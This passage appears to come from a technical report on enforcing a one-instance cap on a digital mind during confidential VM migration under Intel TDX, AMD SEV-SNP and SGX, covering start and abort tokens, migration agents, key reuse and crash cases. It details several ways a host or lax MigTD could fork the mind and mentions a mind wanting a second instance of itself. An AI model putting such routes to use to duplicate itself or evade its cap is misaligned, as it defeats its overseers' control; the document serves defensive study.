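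The library in M thus determines when the source is finished, while the service ensures that only one destination can start. However, the library's part is optional, and a developer can allow the host to resume the original after the export. Nakatsuka and colleagues call this "forking" the enclave and consider it desirable in some circumstances. An enforcer would have to make sure that the approved version of M's code excludes this option. A more suitable feature for an enforcer is a developer-written function that the library runs after each restore, before M resumes. The function can inspect M's whole state and prevent M from resuming. M's code could use it to count its own moves and stop after an agreed number.

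CTR moves only memory. Nakatsuka and colleagues leave sealed files and counters to Alder and colleagues' system, so CTR alone doesn't prevent the restart on machine A from an old file. Saving a 1 GB enclave and its host application took 0.95 seconds, and restoring them took 2.55 seconds, mostly to create the new enclave.

They also don't discuss what happens if the key service fails. If it loses M's key after A has blocked M, the encrypted state can't be decrypted and M is lost. To survive a crash, the service would have to store its keys on disk, along with a record of which ones it has released. That record would need the same rollback protection as M's files, because an operator who could restore the service from an earlier backup could collect M's key a second time.

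## How does Intel TDX decide which machine may run a migrated virtual machine?

The SGX designs depend on code inside M's own program to stop M on machine A. Under Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), M runs as a trust domain (TD) and plays no active part in its own migration. Instead, the TDX module on each machine tracks whether M may run there. Intel published a migration specification in September 2025 and released a draft revision for community review in April 2026 (Intel, 2026). The draft covers the states of a migrating TD in detail but may still change.

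### Who does what

The hosts on the two machines organize the move. The host on B creates an empty TD, and both hosts call their module's functions in sequence and carry the encrypted data across the network. They can delay, drop or repeat that data, but they can't read it, and the module detects any change.

The TDX module encrypts M's state as it leaves A and decrypts it as it arrives on B. It also records an operation state for each TD, such as "running" or "paused for export". The host can call any function at any time, but the module returns an error if the TD's current state doesn't allow the call.

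The remaining component is the migration TD (MigTD), a small TD that runs alongside M. Each machine has one, and the two MigTDs attest each other, check that the move complies with a migration policy, and pass on the encryption keys. A policy can require certain processor features, minimum security versions and particular MigTDs on the other machine. TDX doesn't prescribe a policy, and any vendor may write a MigTD. Intel's *MigTD* is a published example that is written in Rust and can run in 32 MB of memory.

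A MigTD has to run only until the keys have arrived. After that, the hosts carry messages between the two modules.

### From the first binding to the commit point

M can migrate only if the host sets a "migratable" attribute when it creates M. Before the module finalizes M's launch measurement, the host must also bind a MigTD to M or register the hash of the MigTD it will bind later. This lets the enforcer see the choice when M first requests its secrets.

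The host on B creates a skeleton, which is a TD's control structures without memory contents. It then binds a MigTD to the skeleton as well.

Next, the MigTDs exchange the session keys. A's module generates a forward key, which protects everything sent from A to B. A's MigTD reads this key and sends it over a secure channel to B's MigTD, which writes it into the skeleton. A backward key, generated on B, protects messages from B to A and takes the opposite route. The hosts don't have access to either key.

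The host on A can now start the export by calling TDH.EXPORT.STATE.IMMUTABLE, which sends the settings that never change after launch. M enters the state LIVE_EXPORT and keeps running while the host sends M's memory in several rounds of pre-copy.

When little is left to send, the host calls TDH.EXPORT.PAUSE. The module checks that all of M's virtual processors have stopped, then prevents them from running again and blocks changes to M's memory. This starts the blackout. The host then sends the last changed pages and the remaining state, such as the contents of the processor registers.

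The host then asks A's module for a start token, a short authenticated message confirming that A will not run M. The module issues the token only if the export is complete up to that point, and it moves M into the POST_EXPORT state. B's module checks the token on arrival, but M can't run on B until the host there commits the import. The host can do so with TDH.IMPORT.COMMIT, which allows more memory to arrive while M is running, or with TDH.IMPORT.END, which closes the session.

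| Step | M's state on A | M's state on B | Where M may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MigTDs have exchanged the keys | RUNNABLE | UNINITIALIZED | A |
| Export starts, with pre-copy | LIVE_EXPORT | MEMORY_IMPORT | A |
| Host pauses M | PAUSED_EXPORT | MEMORY_IMPORT, then STATE_IMPORT | Neither |
| A issues the start token | POST_EXPORT | STATE_IMPORT | Neither |
| B accepts the start token | POST_EXPORT | POST_IMPORT | Neither |
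| Host calls TDH.IMPORT.COMMIT | POST_EXPORT | LIVE_IMPORT | B |
| Host calls TDH.IMPORT.END | POST_EXPORT | RUNNABLE | B |

The commit point is therefore the call to TDH.IMPORT.COMMIT, or to TDH.IMPORT.END if the host skips TDH.IMPORT.COMMIT. Intel defines the blackout as lasting until M may run on B, although it writes in one passage that issuing the start token ends the blackout.

After the commit, A may still hold M's entire memory, but the host can't use it, because only an abort token from B can return M from POST_EXPORT to a runnable state. The host also can't export M again, for example to a third machine, C, because a new export can start only from RUNNABLE or LIVE_IMPORT.

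With TDX, B receives the migration key before any of M's memory, whereas the enclave in Gu and colleagues' design withheld the key until the very end. By the time A pauses M, B may therefore hold nearly all of M in usable form, and only the module on B prevents M from running there.

### How the modules keep out stale pages

During pre-copy, M keeps changing its memory, so the host may send several versions of the same page. Suppose M rejects a request and records the rejection on a page that A has already sent. A sends the new version in a later round. If the host could make B load the old version, M would resume on B without the record of that rejection.

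The first safeguard is on A, where the module tracks which pages have changed since it exported them. In the standard method, the module blocks writes to a page before exporting it. If M then tries to write there, the processor interrupts M, and the host has to unblock the page before M can continue. The page then counts as "dirty" until the host exports it again, and the module does not issue a start token while any page is dirty. Intel also describes a second method that lets M write without interruption. The processor marks changed pages, and the module scans for them after the pause. This method was still unreleased when Intel wrote the April 2026 draft.

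The next safeguard protects the data on its way to B. Memory travels in bundles of up to 512 pages of 4 KB each, and the host can send bundles over several parallel streams to use more of the network. Each bundle carries a counter, and B's module accepts bundles within a stream only in order. But the old version of a page might travel in one stream and the new version in another, and the per-stream counters can't show which version is newer.

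Intel solves this by dividing the migration into epochs, which roughly correspond to the rounds of pre-copy. Each page can cross only once per epoch. At the end of an epoch, A's module issues an epoch token containing the number of bundles it has exported so far. B's module starts the next epoch only if it has received them all, and rejects any bundle from an earlier epoch.

In the example, if a dishonest host withholds the new version of the page, B's count of bundles is too low and B won't accept the next token. If the host delivers the old version late, B rejects it because it belongs to a past epoch. The start token is a special epoch token with the number 0xFFFFFFFF, so B can't accept it until everything from the earlier rounds has arrived.

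After the start token, M's memory on A can no longer change, so the order of the remaining pages doesn't matter. B's module accepts them only at addresses that are still empty, so a late page can't overwrite a newer one.

All of this assumes that the host can't forge a token. The modules protect each message with AES-GCM, an encryption method that also authenticates. It requires an initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. With a repeated IV, an attacker could learn something about the encrypted data and might be able to forge messages. The module constructs the IV as

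$$\mathrm{IV} = 0^{16} \,\|\, s \,\|\, c$$

where 0¹⁶ is a string of 16 zero bits, *s* is the 16-bit number of the stream, and *c* is a 64-bit counter. The counter goes up with every use, even if the module then discards the result. At a billion uses per second, it would take more than 580 years to run out.

### Two ways to cancel a move

Until the start token exists, the host on A can cancel the migration without any message from B by calling TDH.EXPORT.ABORT. M then resumes on A. B may already have M's memory and the key, but its module won't let M run without the start token.

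A host might try to get around this by cancelling the move to B, starting another one to C, and giving B the start token meant for C. This fails because every session needs new keys, so the token for C doesn't verify under the key that B received earlier.

Once A's module has issued the start token, A can't cancel the migration alone, because M might already be running on B. The host on B has to call TDH.IMPORT.ABORT. B's module then puts its copy of M into the FAILED_IMPORT state and issues an abort token to confirm that B will not run M. The host carries the token back to A, whose module verifies it with the backward key and lets M resume.

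B's module can either commit or issue an abort token, but not both. Once it issues the token, the host can only destroy the copy on B, so a dishonest host gains nothing by requesting a token early and saving it for later.

A stops running M before B starts, so TDX doesn't need both to happen at the same instant. From the start token onwards, B alone decides which machine may run M. This protects the cap, but A has to wait for B's answer, and if none arrives, M stays suspended.

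One sentence in the April 2026 draft contradicts this account, almost certainly because it is missing the word "not". In its overview of aborted migrations, Intel writes that TDH.IMPORT.ABORT leaves the TD on B in a state where "it can run". If it could, a host could run M on B and use the abort token to resume M on A. But the accompanying diagram has the label "TD May Not Run on Destination Platform", and according to the table of states, a TD in FAILED_IMPORT will not run.

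Elsewhere in the specification, Intel states that either the source or the destination TD may run after a migration, but not both, even if an error forces the hosts to abort. Intel says the protocol will "help ensure" this.

### How much of this does the hardware enforce?

The processor protects the memory of both M and the TDX module from the host, but the rules about tokens and states exist only in the module, which is software. POST_EXPORT is a value in one of M's control structures. M stays stopped on A because the module checks that value whenever the host asks to run M.

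This still improves substantially on self-destroy in SGX, where the flag that stopped M was in M's own memory. A bug in M can no longer expose the migration key or clear the flag, and a digital mind that wants a second instance of itself can't tamper with the protocol from inside its TD. M might still send out its own memory as ordinary data, so the enforcer would want to run M inside an interpreter or emulator here too.

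The modules on A and B must both work correctly. If B's module had a flaw that let it run M without a start token, the host could fork M by cancelling the migration on A. Intel acknowledges a broader version of this problem. M trusts its MigTD, which trusts other MigTDs and, through them, other machines. In effect, M's trusted computing base covers the whole pool of machines it might migrate to. Each machine an operator adds to the pool is another place where a flaw could break the cap.

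The host can also replace the module while M is running, without shutting down the TDs. Intel calls this a TD-preserving update. The operator can use it to fix a flaw without moving M. However, the code enforcing the one-instance rule may then not be the code the enforcer checked at M's launch. A new attestation would show the new version.

### What keeps one key from reaching two destinations?

A's module stops M and issues a single start token, but it has no information about where that token will go. None of the bundle header fields that Intel lists identifies the destination machine. Any skeleton with the right forward key can decrypt M's memory and verify the token.

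Suppose the MigTD on A gives the same forward key to both B and C, and the host sends a copy of all the traffic to each machine. The modules on B and C each receive a complete series of bundles followed by a valid start token, so each allows the host to commit. M now runs on both B and C, although A and the modules on B and C have followed every rule.

The host could also resume M on A while M runs on B. The MigTD on A stores only one backward key, say the one from C. If the host commits the import on B and aborts the one on C, A's module receives a valid abort token from C and lets M resume.

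Intel warns of the first danger in its instructions for exchanging keys, which state that a MigTD "must never send the same key value to more than one peer MigTD". To send a key again, the MigTD must read a new one from the module.

The module makes this rule easy to follow, because it generates a new key every time the MigTD reads one. An honest MigTD that contacts B, gives up and then contacts C sends them different keys, and the export can use only one of them. But the module can't detect whether the MigTD has kept a key and sent it twice, so the MigTD's code has to prevent that.

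The warning covers only the sending side. A host may bind one MigTD to several TDs, so a badly written MigTD on B could apparently write one forward key into two skeletons there, and both could then import M. An enforcer should also look for code that prevents this.

So the single-instance guarantee depends on both the modules, which ensure that M has stopped on A before it starts anywhere else, and the MigTDs, which ensure that it can start in only one place. A flaw in either is enough to produce a duplicate.

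Intel describes its own MigTD as sample code that shows the concept. It comes with unit tests and with fuzzing tests, which feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs. The default policy covers approved processor families and their security levels. The documentation doesn't explain how the code restricts each key to one peer, so an enforcer would have to examine the code.

The exact version of MigTD matters because MigTD can be built to accept any peer. One sample command in the build instructions includes the option "test_disable_ra_and_accept_all", which, as its name suggests, turns off remote attestation and accepts every peer for testing. In real use, a MigTD built with this option could send M's key to ordinary software on the operator's laptop, which could decrypt M and make as many copies as the operator wanted.

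### What the enforcer can check and refuse

M's attestation report contains the migratable attribute and a hash that identifies the MigTD bound to M.

The simplest policy for an enforcer is to refuse secrets to any M that has the migratable attribute. The module never exports an M without that attribute, so no mistake in a MigTD or on another machine can cause migration to fork it. But the operator can't move such an M when A needs repairs, so it has to stop and restart from a saved state, or is lost if there is none.

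An enforcer who wants to allow moves can instead approve one MigTD and refuse all others. This works only if the hash covers everything important. A MigTD's launch measurement includes its code and any built-in policy. But the host may also configure the policy later, and Intel expects the MigTD to record such changes in its run-time measurement registers. When the host binds the MigTD to M, it can select which fields go into the hash. If it leaves out these registers, two MigTDs with very different policies could have the same hash. The enforcer should therefore check which fields the hash covers as well as the hash itself.

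To confirm which program a hash represents, the enforcer can build the program and calculate the hash independently. Intel provides a tool for this. The hashes match only if both parties build the program under the same user name and in the same directory, so Intel also supplies a standard build environment.

Approving the MigTD on A isn't enough, because a different MigTD controls M after the move. B's module calculates a new hash for the MigTD on B, and that MigTD then handles any move from B to C. If the strict MigTD on A accepts a lax one on B, the lax one could give M's next forward key to ten machines. The enforcer therefore has to confirm that the approved policy admits only equally strict MigTDs, and that these in turn admit only strict ones.

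Intel doesn't require a TD to attest again after it moves, reasoning that the first report already identifies the MigTD and its policy, and so indirectly every machine M might reach. A cautious enforcer could still ask for a new report from time to time. The new report would show the MigTD now in charge and the processor and module versions on M's current machine. Like any attestation, it would not reveal whether another copy of M exists elsewhere.

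### Replacing the MigTD with an extension of the module

In the draft *TDX Module Extension for Pre-Migration*, Intel (2025) proposes replacing MigTDs with an extension of the TDX module. The host on each machine would call a single function, TDH.MIG.SETUP, repeatedly until it reported success. During these calls, the extensions on A and B would attest each other, check the policy, exchange the keys and close the connection. The protocol for pausing and committing would stay the same.

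The biggest change for the enforcer concerns the migration policy. The host would store a hash of the policy in M's settings before M's launch measurement is final, and nobody could change the hash while M exists. M's attestation report would include this hash. At each migration, the host would supply the full policy, and the module would reject it if it didn't match the hash.

This would remove the risk that M passes from a strict MigTD to a lax one, because the same policy would apply to every later move. The operator also couldn't choose a MigTD from a careless vendor. The report would have separate fields for the initial policy and the one currently in force. Intel says the policy can't change, so the two should always match, but an enforcer could easily check this by comparing them.

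The extension would belong to the trusted computing base of every migratable TD. Intel says a flaw in the extension couldn't compromise the module. The flaw could still compromise M, because the extension would decide who receives M's keys.

In the draft, the extensions exchange "unique per-session" keys, but no rule explicitly forbids giving one key to two destinations. Intel deliberately omits the internal design from the document and reserves the right to change it. An enforcer would no longer have to evaluate MigTDs from different vendors, but would have to rely on Intel to limit each key to one destination. With the current design, the enforcer can at least choose a MigTD whose code is public.

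The draft also reserves space in the attestation report for the hash of an audit log, but it doesn't specify what the log would record. If the log listed M's migrations, an enforcer could use it to see whether M had moved and how often. A log inside M would still not be enough to detect a fork, because each instance would have its own log and both logs could look normal.

### Is TDX migration available today?

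Intel has defined the interface and published a sample MigTD, but a working service also needs host software that creates the skeleton, calls the export and import functions, transfers the bundles and handles errors. A cloud provider that can run TDs may not have this software.

On Linux, Intel's MigTD needs versions of KVM (the kernel's virtualization component) and QEMU (the virtual machine program) that support TDX 1.5. It also needs the TDX attestation software and a host that provides the calls a MigTD uses to get its signed attestation statement. Intel's sample commands include QEMU options for binding a MigTD to a TD, either by identifying a running MigTD or by giving its hash in advance. These instructions show how to set up the key exchange on a test machine, but they don't establish that a standard Linux distribution can carry out the whole migration.

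Intel's documents don't name a cloud provider that offers TDX migration to customers, and Intel declines in the specification to guarantee that the interfaces will be available in future products. The pre-migration extension is at an even earlier stage. Its draft doesn't yet assign the feature bit that a host would use to check whether a module supports it.

A host can check whether its own module supports migration by reading a feature list, in which bit 0 stands for the standard export method. The enforcer can't read that list on the operator's machine, but it doesn't need to in order to keep M in one place. If M's attestation report shows that the migratable attribute is off, the module won't export M, whatever the operator's software supports.

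## Who prevents a duplicate when AMD SEV-SNP uses a migration agent?

AMD divides the work of migration differently from Intel. Its protected virtual machines depend on firmware that runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip that manages their keys. In SEV-SNP, this firmware can stop M on machine A. The rest of the one-instance rule depends on a migration agent, a helper virtual machine whose behaviour AMD leaves mostly unspecified.

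### The older scheme had no agent

AMD developed SEV in 2016 and, a year later, SEV-ES, which also protects the processor's register contents. In both, M's owner sets a policy at launch and the firmware enforces it. The "no send" bit forbids sending M to any other machine, and the "domain" bit limits M to machines in the same domain. A's firmware authenticates B's firmware before sending anything.

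The host carries out the move with a series of commands on each machine. AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020) defines them, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes how Linux uses them:

1. SEND_START gives A's firmware the certificates of machine B and sets up the encryption for the transfer. RECEIVE_START does the equivalent on B.
2. SEND_UPDATE_DATA encrypts a region of M's memory for the transfer, and RECEIVE_UPDATE_DATA loads it on B. A second pair of commands moves the register contents.
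3. SEND_FINISH deletes the encryption context for the transfer on A. RECEIVE_FINISH makes M ready to run on B.

The Linux kernel documentation lists a "sending" state for M on A, but no state for a virtual machine that has already been sent. It also doesn't state whether A's firmware would refuse to run M after SEND_FINISH.

The order of the last steps is a bigger problem. Until it calls SEND_FINISH, the host can call SEND_CANCEL and try again with another machine. In the Linux interface, SEND_FINISH produces no message for B, and RECEIVE_FINISH doesn't require one from A. A dishonest host could apparently transfer everything, start M on B, then cancel the migration on A and keep M there too. In TDX, the start token prevents this.

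*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) explains that AMD designed the older versions of SEV for a host that might contain bugs but was not malicious.

### A virtual machine that controls the move

SEV-SNP came out in 2020 and treats the host as fully untrusted. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the migration agent is an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and the host binds it to M when M launches. M can have only one agent, but an agent can manage many virtual machines.

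During the launch, the agent supplies a root key from which M can derive sealing keys. The root key moves with M, so M can still open its sealed files on B. M can also request keys derived from a secret in the chip, but these keys differ from machine to machine.

One bit in M's policy determines whether M may have a migration agent. Nobody can change the policy while M exists, and the policy moves with M to the next machine. M's attestation report contains the policy and the agent's report ID.

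The report ID identifies one running instance of the agent, not the agent's code. An enforcer therefore needs a second attestation report, from the agent itself, to check that the IDs match and that the agent runs approved code. AMD recommends checking both reports because the agent is part of M's trusted computing base.

M gets a new agent when it arrives on B, so, as with Intel's MigTDs, a strict agent on A does little to prevent duplicates if the agent on B is lax.

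### Exporting and importing M

The firmware keeps a small record for each virtual machine, called the guest context. M's context contains its policy, launch measurement, encryption keys and message counters. In an ordinary migration, the host moves M's memory and the agents move this context:

1. The host on A swaps out all of M's memory. The firmware encrypts each page under M's offline encryption key and records its address, permissions and authentication tag in a metadata page. The host then swaps out the metadata pages too. The entry for the last one, the root entry, goes into M's context.
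2. The agent on A sends the firmware an export request (MSG_EXPORT_REQ) that identifies M's context page. The firmware checks that this agent belongs to M and that M is in the running state. It then returns a copy of the context.
3. The agent on A sends the context to the agent on B. AMD doesn't specify how.
4. The host on B creates an empty context page, and the agent there sends an import request (MSG_IMPORT_REQ) containing M's context. B's firmware installs the context, gives M a new report ID and registers the agent on B as M's agent.
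5. The host on B swaps M's memory back in and starts M.

The context is less than a kilobyte long, but M's memory is useless without it because it contains the key to every page. The root entry lets B's firmware detect an altered or outdated page. M can't do much while its memory is swapped out, so the blackout grows with the size of M, as it does with stop-and-copy in SGX.

TDX protects each migration with new session keys. In SEV-SNP, a guest VM's offline encryption key moves with it, and AMD describes no step that replaces the key. If the host has stored the guest's encrypted pages from several moves, a single leaked guest context would probably be enough to decrypt them all.

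### A stops, but the context can be used again

The export request includes a flag, IMI_EN. AMD states that if the agent sets it to 0, the firmware "makes the exported guest unable to run on this platform". M has therefore stopped on A by the time the agent has a context to send. As in TDX, stopping M doesn't depend on code inside it.

But the firmware on B checks that the host has supplied a valid, empty context page and that the context contains a valid root entry, not whether anyone has used the context before. The context doesn't specify a destination or include a number that would make it valid only once.

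The agent on A could therefore send the same context to both B and C, and both machines would accept it. An agent on B could also import it into two context pages on the same machine. In either case, two copies of M would be running, even though the firmware had stopped the original and carried out every check that AMD lists.

The agent could also import the context into a new page on A. An honest agent may need to do this, because AMD defines no message for cancelling an export. If the network fails before the context leaves A, importing it back is apparently the only way to resume M there. If the context has already reached B, importing it on A creates a duplicate.

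The migration agent is responsible for preventing a duplicate, because the host can't cause a second import by itself. The agent encrypts and numbers its messages to the firmware, so the firmware rejects a repeated import request.

The agent also has more power over M than a MigTD has. It can read and edit M's context, which includes the key to M's memory. AMD expects some edits, such as a correction to M's clock. None of the listed import checks would detect a replaced launch measurement, so a dishonest agent could presumably give a different program M's identity.

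### When M helps with its own migration

SEV-SNP also supports guest-assisted migration, which AMD introduced to speed up transfers. Part of M's code, the Initial Migration Image (IMI), copies M's memory from inside the protected boundary. The firmware measures the IMI separately when M first launches.

For this kind of move, the agent sets IMI_EN to 1 in the export request. The firmware returns M's context without a root entry and lets M keep running on A, because M still has to send its memory.

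The host on B launches a virtual machine that contains only the migration image. The agent on B then sends an absorb request (MSG_ABSORB_REQ) with M's context. The firmware compares the measurement of the new image with the one recorded in M's context. If they match, the firmware replaces the image's context with M's but keeps the new report ID. The image on B can then rebuild M from the pages that arrive.

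The firmware never stops M on A in this procedure. AMD writes only that the migration image is "expected to make itself not runnable" at the end. M would have to disable itself, as in Gu and colleagues' SGX design, and a flaw in the image could leave M running on both machines. AMD also lists no check against absorbing the same context twice.

The agent decides which procedure to use, so an enforcer who doesn't want to rely on code inside M should approve only an agent that always sets IMI_EN to 0.

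Forbidding an agent may not be enough to keep M on one machine. AMD writes in its overview of migration that nobody can export a virtual machine that started without an agent, but it writes in its description of the export request that such a virtual machine may export itself. AMD also defines a separate absorb request, MSG_ABSORB_NOMA_REQ, for migration without an agent.

The firmware accepts a self-export only from the most privileged of the four software levels inside a virtual machine. The enforcer could therefore require that M's mind run at a lower level, with approved code above it that never requests an export. Under TDX, switching off the migratable attribute is enough to prevent an export.

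### What the agent would have to record

AMD makes the agent enforce M's migration policy but doesn't specify what that policy should contain. For a one-instance licence, the agent on A would need to record whether M is running, whether the agent has exported M but still holds the context, and where it has sent the context.

While the agent still holds the only copy, it can safely import M on A again. After sending the context to B, the agent must not send the context anywhere else or use it on A, even if B never replies. It may do so only if the agent on B confirms that it has not imported M and never will. This confirmation is equivalent to the abort token in TDX.

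The agent on B must also keep a record. The two agents could give each transfer a unique number, which the agent on B would accept only once. If it refused a transfer, it would have to record the refusal permanently so that a delayed copy of the context couldn't start M later.

The host can't change these records while the agents are running, because SEV-SNP protects the agents' memory. But an agent might have to restart. If it kept its records on disk, they would need the same rollback protection as M's own files. If it kept them only in memory, a restart would erase them, along with any context the agent was holding. That wouldn't violate the cap, but M could be lost permanently.

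The enforcer must also prevent anyone from duplicating the agent, since two agents with the same records could each send M to a different machine. The agent should therefore have no migration agent of its own and no code for exporting itself. Finally, the agent on A must use attestation to check the code of the agent on B, although an attacker with a stolen AMD endorsement key could defeat this check.

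### What the formal analysis covers

Paradžik and colleagues used Tamarin to build what they describe as the first comprehensive formal model of the SEV-SNP software interface. Jangid and colleagues had earlier used the same tool to find flaws in SGX programs. The model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and migration. Its adversary controls the host and the network, can start any number of virtual machines, and can corrupt firmware and extract keys.

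The analysis covers 114 properties, of which 42 concern security and most of the others help Tamarin complete its proofs. All but five of the security properties hold. For example, the adversary can't learn M's keys without first compromising another key or one of M's agents, and two virtual machines can't end up with the same key derived from the root key.

None of the 42 properties states that only one instance exists after a migration. The model also assumes a secure channel between the agents, on which the adversary can't read, change or replay messages. It therefore assumes much of what the agents would have to do to prevent a duplicate.

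Paradžik and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the adversary could replay messages between agents. Tamarin found an attack that exposed the key M uses to communicate with the firmware. Two instances imported from the same context start with the same communication key and message counter, so they can encrypt different messages with the same key and initialization vector, which breaks the encryption. A duplicate would endanger M's secrets as well as violate its licence.

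The model is also limited to two migrations per virtual machine and leaves out guest-assisted migration and firmware updates, so the safety of the absorb request is still unproved.

### An attestation report from the wrong machine

The five failures all occur because M's communication key moves with M and the messages between M and the firmware aren't tied to a particular machine. Firmware on B can therefore answer a request that M made on A.

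Suppose A has outdated firmware and B is fully patched. While running on A, M requests an attestation report. The host delays the request, migrates M to B, and gives the request to the firmware there. The report lists B's chip and firmware version, so M appears to the enforcer to have been on B when it made the request.

In four of the attacks, M or the firmware accepts a message from the wrong machine. The fifth produces the misleading report. Paradžik and colleagues also proved weaker versions of all five properties. A valid report still shows that a genuine M requested it on some machine, but not necessarily on the one named in the report.

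A host could mislead the enforcer even without this weakness. It could run M on the vulnerable machine, move it briefly to the patched one whenever a report was due, and then move it back. Every report would be accurate, but the enforcer would get a false picture of where M spends its time.

Both tricks make it harder for an enforcer to keep M off machines with known flaws, where an attacker might be able to extract its state, but neither creates a second M. Paradžik and colleagues reported their findings to AMD but haven't carried out the attacks on real hardware. That would require a malicious host that supports SEV-SNP migration, and they knew of no open-source host that supported it.

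Changing the communication key after every move would prevent the five attacks. But the key is stored in M's memory, and Paradžik and colleagues don't see how to replace it without restarting M. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that slight changes to the design would let third parties detect migrations to vulnerable machines, but they dropped this claim from the abstract of the later version.

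Instead, they now propose that AMD specify the policy an agent must enforce. In their model, the agent moves M only between machines with the same firmware version, which stops the host from alternating between a vulnerable machine and a patched one. They also suggest that attestation reports describe the set of machines M may run on, since the name of the current machine can soon be out of date.

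M's report ID already gives the enforcer a limited way to detect a move, because it changes with every import. If the ID in M's latest report differs from the ID in the previous report, M has probably moved. But the enforcer would see the same change if the operator had created a second M and requested the latest report from that copy.

### Can operators use SEV-SNP migration yet?

In 2024, AMD had not yet added migration of SEV-SNP virtual machines to its own version of QEMU. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud all use SEV-SNP, according to Paradžik and colleagues, but that doesn't show that their customers can migrate these virtual machines.

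Developers discussed the remaining work at KVM Forum 2024, a Linux virtualization conference. Gupta's *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* starts from the problem that only code within M's own guest context can read M's private memory. To copy this memory while M runs, the host needs extra virtual processors that run a small trusted program inside that context.

Gupta describes two ways to provide them. One is a "mirror VM", a temporary second virtual machine that shares M's memory and runs only the trusted program, so it isn't a second M. The other adds "shadow" virtual processors to M's own virtual machine. In both designs, QEMU's migration threads run as these additional processors.

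The mirror VM couldn't share the private memory because guest_memfd, the Linux interface for that memory, ties it to a single virtual machine. Shadow processors avoid this problem, but Linux still needed a way to give them identifiers that didn't clash with those of M's ordinary processors.

Gupta's list also includes a handshake for mutual attestation and key exchange, a record of changed pages, and a check at the end of the migration. It doesn't include a step that permanently stops the source, so developers would have to add one before this kind of migration could enforce a cap on M.

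The documentation for Linux kernel 6.16, released in 2025, still describes send and receive commands only for the older SEV scheme. For SEV-SNP it lists three commands, all for launching a virtual machine. To migrate M under SEV-SNP with that version, an operator would have to write or obtain both the missing host software and an agent that the enforcer would approve.

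## What happens when a machine crashes or the network splits during a move?

TDX and SEV-SNP can both stop M on machine A before it can start on machine B. Between the stop and the start, M runs on neither machine, and a crash or network split during that gap can make this permanent. No protocol can remove this risk without also allowing a duplicate.

### Why A can't decide on its own

Suppose A has stopped M and sent B the message that allows B to start it. A then receives no reply. Either of two things may have happened:

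- B received the message and started M, but the network lost every reply.
- The message never reached B, so M isn't running anywhere.

If the messages from B are lost, A receives nothing whether B has started M or not, so its software will do the same thing in both cases. If A resumes M when B has already started it, there are two instances, and if A keeps waiting when B never started M, there are none. A longer timeout doesn't help, because B could be running M no matter how long A has gone without a reply.

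Extra confirmations don't help either. Suppose some protocol always ended with exactly one machine able to run M, whichever messages the network lost. Take a successful move, in which A gives up M and B takes it over, and number the delivered messages from 1 to *n*. If the network instead loses message *n* and everything sent after it, the machine that sent message *n* still receives exactly what it received before, so it makes the same decision. The other machine must then also decide as before, because otherwise there would be two instances of M or none.

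The same reasoning applies to message *n* − 1, and so on down to message 1. With no messages left, A would give up M and B would take it over although neither had received anything from the other. But B would then have no M to run, so no such protocol exists.

The proof assumes the network may lose any number of messages. If both machines survive and the network recovers, they can retry until M runs on one of them. But no protocol can guarantee when that will happen, and retrying is useless if B never comes back.

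### Two generals and a blocked database

Database designers ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. Gray (1978) presented it in *Notes on data base operating systems* as a story about two generals who must attack together, because either would be defeated alone. They can communicate only through messengers, who may never arrive. Dahlin, in lecture notes on the problem, gives the example of moving a directory from one file server to another. He adds that no guarantee is possible even if every message gets through and no machine crashes, because the machines can't know that in advance.

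In the Two Generals problem, an attack by either general alone is a disaster. M's enforcer faces an easier problem because only a duplicate breaks the cap. A protocol can therefore protect the cap by always accepting the risk that M runs nowhere instead of risking a duplicate.

Two-phase commit, a standard method for transactions that involve several machines, has a similar weakness. A coordinator asks each machine whether it is ready, and a machine that answers yes can no longer back out on its own. The coordinator then tells all of them either to commit or to cancel. If the coordinator fails before it announces the decision, a machine that has answered yes has to wait. In TDX, A is in this position once it has issued the start token, and B is the coordinator.

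Gray and Lamport, in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, compare two-phase commit with consensus algorithms, which spread the decision over several machines and don't block as long as a majority of them work. For M, five trusted recorders could store the decision. B would need a majority to record "B" before it could start M, and A would need a majority to record "A" before it could resume M. Any two majorities share at least one recorder, so if no recorder supported both, M couldn't run in both places. (A real algorithm also needs rules for a split vote.)

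If a fire destroyed B before the recorders had chosen it, A could resume M without B's help. If the fire came after that choice, M would be lost unless the recorders could safely reverse it. A would still have to wait if it lost contact with a majority of the recorders. Neither Intel nor AMD describes such a system for migration.

Database servers have another advantage over M's machines because they can recover from a crash. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) is an early account of how to keep stored data reliable through crashes. A server that has written its decisions to disk can read them after a restart and finish the protocol. But TDX keeps M's memory encrypted under what Intel calls an "ephemeral key". If A loses power, it can't decrypt that memory again, so M is gone from A even if the machine is undamaged.

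### Who can run M after each kind of failure

The table shows how Intel's April 2026 draft applies to failures at different points in a TDX migration, assuming nobody has a stored image of M.

| Failure | Who can run M? | Is M recoverable? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails before it issues the start token | Nobody | No, because B's module won't run M without the token | Nobody can help |
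| B fails before A issues the start token | A | Yes, with nothing lost | A's host cancels the migration |
| The network splits after A issues the start token | B, if the token arrived and B's host commits; otherwise nobody | Yes, if both machines survive | B's host commits or aborts; if it aborts, it must get the abort token to A |
| Fire destroys B after the start token but before the commit | Nobody | Not by Intel's procedure, although A still holds M | Nobody can help, unless B had already sent an abort token |
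| The network loses the success message | B | M is already safe on B | A's host asks again, then removes the old copy |
| A fails during post-copy | B, until M needs a missing page | Only if somebody saved the missing pages | B's host imports the saved pages |
| A host withholds a token | Nobody | Yes, if the host hands it over while both machines survive | The host that has the token |

The two machines can never both run M at the same time. In most of these cases M survives or may survive, but this often depends on how the hosts behave.

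**Network splits.** The hosts can resolve an interrupted move without a working network, because a token is a short piece of data that they can store, resend, or carry over on a memory stick. None of the header fields that Intel lists contains a date or an expiry time, so a token that arrives a month late should still work. If the start token arrives damaged, B's module puts its copy of M into the FAILED_IMPORT state. B's host can still request an abort token and send it to A, where M can resume.

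B's host must keep that abort token until A has accepted it. Once the host removes the failed copy of M, the module destroys that copy's keys and can't issue another token. A cleanup script on B that deletes both the copy and the token too early could therefore leave M permanently suspended on A.

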